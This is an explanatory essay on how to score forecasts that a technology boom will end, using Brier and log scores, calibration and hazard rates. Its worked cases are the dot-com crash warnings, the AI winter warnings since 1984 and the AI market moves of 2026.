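# How to score forecasts about when a technology boom will end

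## What a forecast of a boom's end must state before it can be scored

A technology boom is a period in which investment in a new technology, and usually the share prices of the companies that sell it, rise much faster than in the rest of the economy. Railways, the internet and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) have all had booms. During a boom, some commentators forecast its end and others deny that the end is near. Scoring these forecasts means comparing them with what happened, using a rule that both sides could have read beforehand. Meteorologists have argued about such rules for more than a century, and much of the method comes from their work on forecasting rain.

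A typical forecast is "the bubble will burst", where a bubble is a state in which prices stand far above what the underlying businesses are worth. This forecast cannot be scored because it leaves out four things. It does not define the event, since a burst might be a 20% fall in share prices, an 80% fall or a run of bankruptcies. It sets no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong. It gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecaster thinks a burst is nearly certain or only somewhat likelier than other people think. And it does not name a judge, the person or source that settles whether the event happened. Forecasters call the written rules for deciding whether the event happened "resolution criteria".

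A forecast can include a probability and still not state when the boom will end. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a study in which economists from the University of Cambridge and London Business School used language models to index 170 years of articles in *The Economist*. Based on how intensely the magazine discussed speculation, they put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%. That is the probability that a bubble exists, so someone who accepts it could still expect the bubble to burst next month or in ten years. The headline's "may be" is compatible with either.

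An example of a forecast that anyone could score is "There is a 20% chance that, on at least one trading day in 2027, Nvidia's closing share price will be 50% or more below its highest earlier close, going by the exchange's published prices." This is narrower than "the bubble will burst" and leaves out most of what people mean by a boom. A forecaster can cover more of the boom by making several such forecasts about different parts of it.

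### Three events that "the end" can mean

People use "the end of the boom" for at least three events. A price crash is a large fall in the market value of the companies in the boom, by a stated percentage within a stated time. A funding winter is a large and lasting fall in the money going into the technology. An "AI winter" is a funding winter in AI, usually with less interest in the field as well. A capability slowdown means the technology improves more slowly than before on a stated measure, regardless of prices and funding.

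Whether a forecast of a price crash in the autumn of 2026 came true depends on the threshold it set and when it measured prices. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026), an Associated Press report, shares in the AI chipmaker Nvidia nearly halved from their record of October 6, then recovered to about 34% below it by December 1. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly dropped more than 11% below its own record and recovered to within 5.3% of it. A forecast that Nvidia would fall at least 40% below its record at any point in the quarter would have been right, but the same forecast with a 50% threshold would have been narrowly wrong. A forecast that Nvidia would be at least 40% below its record on December 1 would also have been wrong. The S&P 500 never came close to a 20% drop.

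On the day of that report, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, had just announced that its models had found a theoretical way to crack mathematical problems that encryption depends on, though attackers can't use it in practice. A single finding can't show how fast the technology is improving, so a capability slowdown is still possible. But the Associated Press attributed the fall in prices mainly to investors' worry that AI would not earn enough to justify the spending on it, and named the surprise return of Nvidia's chief executive as a big driver of the recovery, and neither explanation is about how fast the technology improves.

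Funding gives a third answer, and it depends most on the choice of baseline. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly count by the accounting firm, put worldwide venture capital (money that investors put into young private companies) at a record $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion in the second. KPMG's figure for the third quarter was $170.9 billion, as reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). That was 49% below the first quarter, which could look like the start of a downturn, but 42% above the $120.7 billion that KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong, driven by AI* (2025) gave for the third quarter of 2025. The first quarter of 2026 also included a $122 billion raise by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, without which its total would have been lower than the second quarter's.

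The source used to score a forecast can also change the result. KPMG's figures for the three quarters add up to about $731 billion. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, gives $698.3 billion for the same nine months, a record and twice the total of a year earlier. Both counts show funding rising, but a forecast that it would pass $700 billion would be correct only by KPMG's count. Both also cover all venture capital, so neither could settle a forecast about AI funding alone.

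Each of the three events can happen without the others. Prices can crash while laboratories keep improving their products. A technology that has stopped improving can still sell well for years and support the share prices of the companies that make it. A field that depends on government grants can lose its funding without having any share prices to fall. A forecaster who predicts one of these events should get no credit if a different one happens instead.

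### Scoring a stated probability

Once a forecast has an event, a deadline, a probability and a judge, the scorer can turn it into a number. The most common way is due to the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squaring it, and averaging over all forecasts. Writing p for the probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score of n forecasts is

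Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a price crash a 20% chance. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the crash comes and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2 and was exactly double the modern score.

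The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is also better for the log score. The same 20% forecast scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the crash comes and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If a crash happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said the crash was impossible gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score, so their average log score stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. That may be too harsh if they did not mean "impossible" literally.

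Both scores are proper. In plain words, a scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that such rules give a forecaster reason to be careful as well as honest. For the Brier score, a line of algebra is enough to check it. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and says p, the expected score is

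q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part has its minimum, zero, when p equals q, and the second part does not depend on the forecast. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% has an expected score of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

Penalizing the plain difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it, rewards forecasters for misstating their beliefs, though the rule looks just as reasonable as the squared version. A forecaster who believes a crash has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting 0%. Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0% whenever they think a crash is less likely than not, and 100% whenever they think it is more likely than not. Brier used the word "hedging" for forecasting whatever suits the scoring system instead of what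 one thinks will occur.

An improper scoring rule can rank a biased forecaster above an unbiased one when they forecast when something will end. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and scored five invented forecasters on them. Three of the five had the same, best information. One used it correctly, another consistently expected failures too early, and the third consistently expected them too late. The log score and a second proper score both ranked the correct forecaster first, but an improper linear score ranked the early one first. The right ranking was known beforehand in the simulation. With real booms it is not, so a bad rule could rank the wrong forecaster first without anybody noticing.

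### Calibration and base rates

Calibration is one of several qualities that can give a forecaster a good average score. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on experts who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The "boomsters" gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance on average, and 15% of those scenarios came true. The "doomsters" gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true. If every forecast had carried exactly its group's average probability, the Brier scores would have been about 0.38 for the boomsters and 0.44 for the doomsters. Both groups would have done better by saying 50% each time. Because optimists and pessimists about a boom can both be badly calibrated, a fair scorer tests both.

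Calibration alone is a weak standard. Foster and Vohra consider a sequence in which an event happens every second time. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. One who alternates between 10% and 90% in the same pattern is slightly miscalibrated, since the events given 10% never happen, but is plainly more useful than the one who always says 50%, with a Brier score of 0.01 rather than 0.25. Foster and Vohra also prove that a suitable randomized procedure can achieve long-run calibration on any sequence of outcomes without any knowledge of the subject. So a scorer needs the Brier or log score as well as the calibration figures.

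Measuring a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. If someone gives a single forecast of a 20% chance of a crash and the crash comes, we can't tell whether 20% was a bad estimate or a good estimate of something that happens one time in five. Most people who forecast the end of a boom have lived through only two or three booms, which is too few to judge their calibration.

A scorer also needs to compare the forecast with the base rate, which is how often the event happened in comparable past cases. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21 in the modern version of Brier's score. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, where lower is better, so they contained information about which occasions would be wet.

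A low Brier score proves little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate every time. If an event happens in 5% of years, someone who forecasts 5% every year will average about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular year, and so will someone who announces each January that there will be no crash. Long weather records supply the base rate for rain, but the base rate for the end of a boom depends on which past episodes count as comparable and how large a fall counts as an end, and reasonable people choose differently. The best a scorer can do is state these choices before looking at the result.

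### The chance this year and the chance within five years

Forecasts about booms often disagree only in appearance because they cover different periods. The hazard rate is the chance that the boom ends in the next period, given that it has not ended yet. The survival curve gives, for each future date, the forecast probability that the boom is still going. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the probability of survival after n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times:

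Survival after n years = (1 − h)ⁿ

With a hazard rate of 15% a year, the figures are these:

| Year | Chance that the boom ends in that year, seen from today | Chance that it has ended by then | Chance that it is still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 13% | 28% | 72% |
| 3 | 11% | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 9% | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 8% | 56% | 44% |

"It will probably end within five years" and "there is a 15% chance that it ends this year" can therefore express the same belief, even though the first sounds pessimistic and the second optimistic. The table also shows why asking a forecaster to "name the year" gets a misleading answer. The most likely single year is the next one, but the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that the boom will outlast it.

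The arithmetic also works in reverse, to check whether a forecast is consistent. Someone who is 90% sure that a boom will end within five years, at a constant hazard rate, must give it about a 37% chance of ending in each year it reaches. If the same person gives only 10% for the coming year, the hazard rate must jump to about 42% in each of the next four years, and it is fair to ask what will change.

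Once the forecaster has given the whole curve, a scorer can apply the Brier score at every date on it, treating each point as a separate forecast that the boom will have ended by then. Taggart and colleagues use this approach to show for which dates one forecaster beats another. Suppose a boom ends during the third year. Averaged over the ends of the five years, the 15% forecaster scores 0.19, someone certain it would end in the first year scores 0.40, and someone certain it would last beyond the fifth scores 0.60. The first-year forecast does better than the beyond-fifth forecast because it was wrong at two year-ends rather than three. If the boom had ended in the fifth year, their order would have reversed.

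Often the boom has not ended by the time a forecast is scored. Such a case is right-censored, which means the scorer knows only that the end, if there is one, lies after that date. Taggart and colleagues found in a simulation that leaving these cases out favors people who predict an end too early, so the unsettled bets of 2026 need a scoring method that includes them.

### The broken clock problem

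In forecasting, a "broken clock" is a forecaster who makes the same call in every period and so is certain to be right once if the event ever happens. When it does, the last call looks like foresight and people forget the earlier ones. Wilkins notes that the economists who indexed *The Economist* found a similar habit in financial journalism, which they call "crying wolf": writers constantly publish warnings, most of which prove overblown.

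Repeating the same forecast every year can be reasonable. A forecaster who believes a boom has a constant 15% chance of ending in any year it is still running should say so every January until it ends. Four years without an end would not discredit that forecast, which gave the boom a 52% chance of lasting that long. From the outside, though, this forecaster may be hard to tell apart from someone who repeats "the crash is coming" out of habit or to please an audience. Someone who says "not this year" every year will be wrong only in the year the boom ends, but that year matters most to anyone who owns shares. Counting hits and misses therefore favors the person who always denies a crash while the boom lasts, and the person who always predicts one when it ends. How much credit either deserves depends on the probabilities they stated, if they stated any.

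Nine cases follow, each raising a different scoring problem. The warnings before the dot-com crash, the collapse of internet shares that began in 2000, raise the question of how much credit a forecast deserves for the right direction but the wrong date. AI researchers warned in 1984 of a coming AI winter, and the history of such warnings since then helps show how much one correct call proves. Forecasts of the end of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, score differently depending on how the end is defined. A group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, forecast the ends of financial bubbles as time windows, which need their own scoring method. Studies of steep price rises and of press warnings provide the count of false alarms needed for a base rate.

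The remaining four cases concern AI and robotics more directly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions of the form "no earlier than", which are about delay instead of collapse. Claims that AI progress was stalling often included a condition, such as "if developers only make the models larger", so they call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if a stated condition holds. Ed Zitron, a writer who has forecast an AI crash many times, is the example used to show the arithmetic for repeated forecasts. The last case covers bets and prediction markets on an AI crash that resolve at the end of 2026, where the scorer has to start work before the outcome is known.

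## Warnings before the dot-com crash: right direction, wrong date

American share prices rose through most of the 1990s, and computer and internet shares rose fastest. The boom peaked in March 2000, and shares then fell for about two and a half years. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* lists famous investors who doubted the boom before it ended and says all of them were right "eventually".

In 1995 Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said the American stock market was approaching a "blow-off phase", a last steep climb before a fall. The same year Peter Lynch, who had made his name running Fidelity's Magellan fund, said too few investors were worried. Howard Marks, an investor in high-risk corporate debt, wrote in 1996 that every cab driver wanted to talk about hot stocks. Others acted on their doubts. George Soros bet against internet shares, Julian Robertson kept his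 hedge fund out of them, and Warren Buffett refused to own technology companies because he could not tell which would lead the market in ten years.

The best-known warning came from Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who used the phrase "irrational exuberance" in a speech on December 5, 1996. Prices didn't peak until more than three years later, but according to Fortune (2025), people now widely see the speech as the setup for the collapse of 2000.

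### What the forecasters said at the time

In "Fear of Crashing", an article in the magazine *Worth* that Novel Investor's *Happy Hour* reprints at length, Lynch forecast "another big correction" but refused to date it. He said it might come that year, the next, or in the year the Red Sox won the World Series, which they had not done since 1918. Investors usually call a fall of 10% or more a correction, and The Economist counts at least 12 such falls in the Nasdaq in the five years to March 2000. By that definition Lynch was right well before the crash. He advised readers to do almost nothing to prepare, arguing that investors had lost far more money preparing for corrections than in the corrections themselves. The personal-finance columnist Scott Burns attacked the article at the time for being too optimistic about shares.

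The cab drivers come from *Will It Be Different This Time?* (Marks, 1996), a memo to clients dated November 25, 1996. Marks added that his firm, Oaktree, could not tell when a fall would start, how bad it would be, or even whether one would definitely come. Oaktree took some defensive steps but stayed "always fully invested".

In *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, Greenspan (1996) only asked how we know when irrational exuberance has pushed prices too high, leading to a long fall, as in Japan. He gave no date, size or probability for a fall. Economists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan's Longer View* (1996) thought he wanted to cool the market so that he could raise interest rates later without causing a crash. Such a warning is hard to score because, if it works, it prevents the crash and then looks mistaken. That doesn't excuse Greenspan's warning, because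 it didn't cool the market for long. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 144 points in the first half hour of trading the morning after the speech, but CNNfn's *Dow ends wild day down 55* (1996) put its loss for the day at less than 1%. By the spring of 1998, The New York Review of Books reported, the Dow had risen from about 6,500 to more than 9,000 and Greenspan had stopped commenting on share prices.

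### Index levels at the warnings, the peak and the low

Writers on the dot-com crash use two indexes and often call both "the Nasdaq". The Nasdaq Composite covers every company with its main listing on the Nasdaq exchange. The Nasdaq-100 covers only about 100 of the largest and leaves out banks and other financial companies. The Economist gives a rise of nearly 1,100% between 1995 and March 2000, then a fall of more than 80%, which fits the Nasdaq-100. The Composite rose by a little under 600% over the same period and then fell 78%. A forecast that "the Nasdaq" would fall by at least 80% would therefore be right for the Nasdaq-100 and wrong for the Composite.

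The table uses closing levels. Dalio's and Lynch's remarks have no exact dates, so the table gives the levels for December 14, 1995, from the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks Retreat as Investors Take Profits*. For Marks it uses November 29, 1996, four days after the memo. The Composite set its fifth record in a row that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gain of 22.36 Gives Dow 8.2% Advance for November*. The levels for the day of Greenspan's speech are derived from the next morning's report, CNNfn's *Dow tumbles at open* (1996).

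| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| December 14, 1995 (for Dalio and Lynch) | 1,038 | 617 |
| November 29, 1996 (for Marks) | 1,293 | 757 |
| December 5, 1996 (Greenspan) | 1,300 | 744 |
| Peak, March 2000 | 5,049 | 1,527 |
| Low, October 2002 | 1,114 | 777 |

### Direction, timing, size and payoff

Judging whether the warnings were right involves four questions: whether prices fell, when, how far, and what a person who acted on the warning would have gained or lost. The next table gives the answers for the Nasdaq Composite. It includes a second warning by Marks, his January 2000 memo "bubble.com", measured from the first trading day of that month.

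| Warning | Direction | Time from warning to peak | Size of fall forecast | Composite from warning to peak | Composite from warning to 2002 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio and Lynch, 1995 | Right | Over 4 years | None | +386% | +7% |
| Marks, November 1996 | Right | 3 years 3 months | None | +291% | −14% |
| Greenspan, December 1996 | Right | 3 years 3 months | None | +288% | −14% |
| Marks, January 2000 | Right | About 2 months | None | +22% | −73% |

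A forecast that share prices will fall is worth little without a deadline, because they always fall at some point. Marks acknowledged this in a 1996 memo, writing that Oaktree was unlikely to be proved wrong in saying that every rise will be followed by a fall. Some of the optimists the memo doubted had made forecasts that were easier to check. In one survey, 51 of 53 economists expected growth of at least 1.5% in 1997, and the economy grew by more than 4%. The chairman of the oil company Amoco saw no reason why the expansion couldn't last until the turn of the century, and it lasted until March 2001.

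Timing is harder to score because nobody gave a date. How bad it was to be more than three years early depends on the probability the forecaster had in mind. Someone who thought in December 1996 that the boom had a 25% chance of ending each year would have given it a 39% chance of lasting until March 2000, so its survival would not have been very surprising. Someone who thought the yearly chance was 50% would have given it an 11% chance of lasting that long.

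*Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, gives less weight to forecasts without dates. A forecast that looks more than nine months ahead gets a weight of 1, one without a time frame gets 0.25, and vague wording halves the weight. Greenspan's question would get 0.125. A forecaster's accuracy is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts. A vague forecast therefore earns less credit if it comes true, but also a smaller penalty if it fails. If all of a forecaster's statements are equally vague, the weights cancel and the vagueness doesn't affect their accuracy score.

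None of the warnings said how far prices would fall. Greenspan came closest by mentioning Japan, where the main share index had at one point lost more than 60% of its 1989 value. The optimists did give numbers, but these were much too high. Bailey and colleagues cite the financial writer Nir Kaissar, who found that Wall Street strategists' forecasts for the S&P 500 were too high by an average of 26.2% in 2000, 2001 and 2002.

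The payoff from a warning depends on how people acted on it. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Is this 1996 or 1999?* (2025), a post on an investment blog, gives the S&P 500's gains as 33% in 1997, 28% in 1998 and 21% in 1999. Someone who sold $100 of shares after Greenspan's speech therefore missed a rise to about $206 by the end of 1999. Someone who bought at the speech and held until August 2025, through two falls of about 50%, earned just under 10% a year. Lynch's readers, if they followed his advice to do nothing, lost nothing by heeding the warning.

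Those who bet directly against the boom had the worst results. Soros sold internet shares short, meaning he borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Short sellers lose money as the price rises, with no limit on the loss. By 1999 these bets had cost his main fund $700 million, and clients had withdrawn billions more. Yet the Nasdaq Composite never closed below 2,000 in 1999 and was at 1,114 in October 2002, so Soros would have made money shorting a typical Nasdaq share if he could have waited. Avoiding the boom was safer, but it still hurt investors who did it. By 1999 Buffett had trailed the Nasdaq by an average of 15 percentage points a year over five years. Robertson had earned clients 25% a year over two decades, but they left anyway, and he closed his fund on March 30, 2000, 20 days after the Composite peaked.

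Marks's second memo was much better timed, appearing about two months before the peak. In *On Bubble Watch*, a memo written 25 years later, Marks says that it was right and "right fast", and quotes an old saying that being too far ahead of your time is "indistinguishable from being wrong". But even in January 2000 Marks did not forecast an imminent fall. Lee (2025), in *Howard Marks' 4 signs of the top*, quotes the memo's closing lines, which compare predicting an imminent decline in technology shares with standing in front of a freight train.

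### Did prices later fall below their level on the day of the warning?

A crash that starts from a much higher price can leave an early seller no better off. The price-level test therefore checks whether the index later closed below its level on the day of the warning. If it never did, anyone who sold that day had no chance to buy back more cheaply. The economist Scott Sumner argues on the economics website Econlib that a fall in bitcoin from $30,000 to $50 would not vindicate somebody who had called it a bubble at $30.

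The 1995 warnings fail the test on the Nasdaq Composite whatever their exact dates, because the index did not close above 1,100 until February 1996 and its lowest close after the crash was 1,114. Anyone who sold because of Dalio's or Lynch's warning never got a chance to buy back at a lower price in the dot-com crash.

Greenspan's speech passes on the Composite, which first closed below its speech-day level in July 2002, more than five and a half years after the speech, and was 14% below that level at the October low. The chance to profit was short, because the Composite closed below that level only in spells between July 2002 and March 2003 and for a few days in March 2009. Lynch had described how people who hold cash tend to wait at such moments for further falls that never come.

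Greenspan's warning fails if it is scored against the S&P 500 in 2002, when the index's lowest close was still 4% above its level on the day of the speech. The index did not close below that level until February 2009, during a crisis that began with mortgages and had little to do with internet companies. Greenspan had spoken of asset prices in general, so the S&P 500 is arguably the fairer index for his warning. A scorer could credit him by choosing the Composite or deny him credit by choosing the S&P 500.

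Adjusting for inflation changes the answer again. Consumer prices rose about 14% between the speech and October 2002, so in real terms the S&P 500 was about 9% below its speech-day level at the low, before dividends. *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*, from the Washington think tank R Street, applies the same adjustment to the Nasdaq. The inflation-adjusted index had tripled by the end of 1999, was back at its December 1996 level by September 2001, and was 21% below it in February 2009. The piece argues that Greenspan's timing would have been perfect if he had spoken two years later, at the end of November 1998. But that date looks perfect only in hindsight, because the Nasdaq Composite rose to about two and a half times its November 1998 level before it fell.

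The result also depends on when the scorer checks the forecast. In *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered* (2006), the economist Jeremy Siegel judged the speech on its tenth anniversary. He argued that the market of December 1996 was not overvalued, because it had not given poor returns over the following decade. A little over two years after that anniversary, the S&P 500 was 9% below its level on the night of the speech. Neither date is obviously the right one, so a forecaster should name the horizon in advance.

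A long horizon may also suit what such forecasters know. The Economist compared the S&P 500's price, relative to ten years of company earnings, with its later returns for each year from 1990 to 2024. High prices went with low returns over the next ten years, but there was no relationship over one year. The ten-year periods overlap heavily, so they contain only a few independent cases. Dalio made a forecast of this type about the AI boom in Fortune's *‘Don’t sell just because there’s a bubble,’ says Ray Dalio* (2025), where he tells investors to expect low returns for ten years. A scorer can check that forecast in 2035 without deciding when, or whether, the bubble burst.

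The choice of index matters just as much for AI. Landoni and Wang (2025, updated October 2026) report in *AI Bubble* that by October 19 an index of chip companies had fallen about 24% from its June high, while the S&P 500 was still up for the year.

### Forecasts that name an order of events

A forecast without a date can still be disproved if it says which of two events will come first. In July 2013, when the Dow stood at about 15,000, the economist Terry Burnham forecast that it would fall to 5,000 before it rose above 20,000. He repeated the forecast in May 2014. Bailey and colleagues record that the Dow passed 20,000 on January 25, 2017, and had never dropped below 14,700 in between. The forecast had therefore failed, even if the Dow later fell to 5,000. This kind of forecast works against people who keep predicting a crash until one happens, because every new high brings the forecast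 closer to failure. However, it might never resolve if the index stays between the two levels.

The form also allows a rough base rate. Suppose the Dow were a fair gamble, with no tendency to rise or fall. Its expected value when it reached one of the two levels would then equal its starting value. If p is the chance that 5,000 comes first,

5,000p + 20,000(1 − p) = 15,000

which gives p = 1/3. Share prices do tend to rise, however, and over a range this wide the tendency matters a great deal. In the standard textbook model of share prices, the chance is

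p = (3⁻ᵏ − 4⁻ᵏ) / (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)

where 1, 3 and 4 are the three levels in units of 5,000, and k is twice the average yearly growth divided by the square of the typical yearly swing. With growth of 5% and swings of 16%, k is about 3.9 and p is about 1%. Real markets crash more often than this model allows, so the true chance was probably somewhat higher. Burnham gave no probability. If he had meant 60%, his Brier score would have been 0.36, against 0.11 for someone who used the fair-gamble figure of one third.

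A scorer can put the dot-com warnings into the same form by asking whether the Composite halved before it doubled. Measured from its December 1995 level, it doubled in December 1998. Measured from its level at the time of Marks's memo and Greenspan's speech, it doubled in April 1999. Even a warning on the first trading day of 1999 would have failed, because the Composite doubled by February 2000 and its lowest close in 2002 was still slightly more than half its starting level. Measured from January 2000, it halved first, in March 2001. None of these forecasters chose this test, and different thresholds could give different results, but it separates Marks's two memos much more sharply than a score for direction does.

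### Should returns or correct calls decide?

Sumner thinks bubble calls should be judged by investors' total return, not by the share that come true. He imagines that the economist Tyler Cowen predicts in each of 99 months that a different bubble will burst, and each asset goes to zero. Cowen had also called bitcoin a bubble in a post ten years earlier, when it cost $30, so he would be right 99 times out of 100. But an investor who ignored him and put $30 into each of the 100 assets would have turned $3,000 into nearly $30,000, all of it from bitcoin. Sumner would therefore count Cowen as the loser. He believes that markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what the public knows, and he uses the example to argue that bubble calls are useless.

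Readers objected in the comments that scoring by returns rewards luck in a few large cases. One argued that if a huge gain in bitcoin can outweigh 99 losses, the fortune that the investor John Paulson made when the American housing market collapsed should count in favor of bubble calls. Sumner answered that Paulson did poorly afterward and had probably been lucky, and he accepted that Cowen had been unlucky with bitcoin. A second reader noted that if the one survivor were property in Sydney, which had only doubled, the investor in 100 assets would have lost 98% of the money and Cowen would look wise. Sumner agreed that his example works best with highly speculative assets. He would change his mind if funds that invest on bubble theories consistently beat ordinary index funds.

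Both sides are partly right, because a forecast should be scored by its Brier score and investment advice by its returns. If 99 of 100 speculative assets go to zero, a forecast that gave each one a 99% chance of collapse was well calibrated. Buying all 100 can still be wise if the remaining one rises a thousandfold.

If forecasts are scored by whether they came true, the dot-com warnings have a perfect record and the strategists of 2000 to 2002 have a terrible one. Measured by returns at the end of 1999, every warning in the table had cost investors who sold on it a great deal of money, except Marks's second memo, which had not yet appeared. By October 2002, an investor who had sold the Composite on Greenspan's warning was better off than one who had held it, one who had sold on Dalio's was worse off, and one who had sold on Marks's second memo had avoided a 73% loss.

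The reply about luck is especially strong here. Marks held much the same view in November 1996 and January 2000 and claimed no ability to time the market, so most of the difference in payoff between his two memos came from when the boom happened to end. If it had ended in early 1997, Greenspan would have the best score in the table. Adding more warnings would not settle whether the forecasters had skill, because the warnings were all about the same crash and so count as little more than one result.

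## AI winter warnings since 1984: what one correct call shows

Unlike the dot-com warnings, which all concerned one crash, warnings of an AI winter span several decades. People have issued them since 1984. One winter began in 1987, and no funding winter has begun since. People remember the 1984 warning as the correct one.

### What the speakers forecast in 1984

In 1984, companies were rushing into AI, mainly to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In the usual account, the researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned at that year's American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference in Austin, Texas, that an "AI winter" was coming. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits both men with using the term for the approaching bust, but Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, says they used it for a bust in the 1970s.

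*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the conference's panel on the subject. Minsky does not speak in it. Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the discussion, described the winter. He asked the audience to suppose that in five years the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program had collapsed, every start-up had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

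Schank, also at Yale, was gloomier but gave no date. When a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, he said yes, and the student replied that it had already arrived because the conference had no content. Much of what Schank feared was that researchers would abandon science for product development, which would not itself be a funding winter. But he also described how AI might lose its funding. Large companies, he said, were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and when those groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. Later writers describe a domino effect in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank told the panel that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant".

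The other forecasts were milder. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout among makers of AI machines and expert-system companies "in the not too distant future", but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank instead of bursting. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University described four kinds of mistaken expectation about AI and argued that none would make funders withdraw. Some accounts say that he and Schank gave the warning, which reverses McDermott's position.

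### What happened from 1987

The first big failure was in hardware. Many AI programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that American AI researchers preferred. In 1987 the market for them collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year or so. Expert systems declined more slowly, as companies found them costly to update and prone to absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. Government funding fell too. Jack Schwarz took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut AI funding severely, and in 1988 Strategic Computing stopped new spending on AI.

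Drew McDermott's worst case matches these events surprisingly well:

| Worst case described in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA cut AI funding deeply from 1987, and the autonomous vehicle never reached delivery |
| Japan's "fifth generation" computer project goes nowhere | It ended in 1992 without meeting its goals |
| Every start-up fails | Most companies selling Lisp products had failed by the early 1990s |
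| Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Some projects survived the cuts, including a battle-planning system that the military used successfully in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, and some still avoided the term "AI" in the mid-2000s |

He described what happened well but thought it unlikely, so a scorer who looked only at the description would overrate the forecast. If "not very likely" meant 10%, his Brier score for a milder winter within five years is 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

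Ohlander's correct prediction of a shakeout was the panel's best forecast about companies. He wrongly predicted that government support would last, one of the panel's worst forecasts about public money, though support did last for about three more years. Schank correctly predicted disappointment, but he didn't say when the cuts would come or how large they would be.

The causes also differed from those the speakers discussed. Wilson summarizes an explanation by the computer scientist James Hendler, who blamed earlier government cuts that took years to have an effect, AI researchers' habit of disowning their successes, and a rapid fall in hardware prices. Nobody on the panel mentioned the fall in hardware prices, which undercut the Lisp machines.

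The score also depends on when the forecast is checked. When a man from a large company told the panel that his firm was keeping its expectations modest, Schank said he wished he could follow up in two years. In 1986 he would have found the industry still growing, but by 1988 his warning would have looked right.

### The warnings that came later

A fair count of AI winter warnings includes the ones that nobody celebrates. Hendler published "Avoiding Another AI Winter" in 2008, four years before a new boom began. In February 2018, MacWright described the past winters on a personal blog but explained that the post was not a bet, so it can't be scored.

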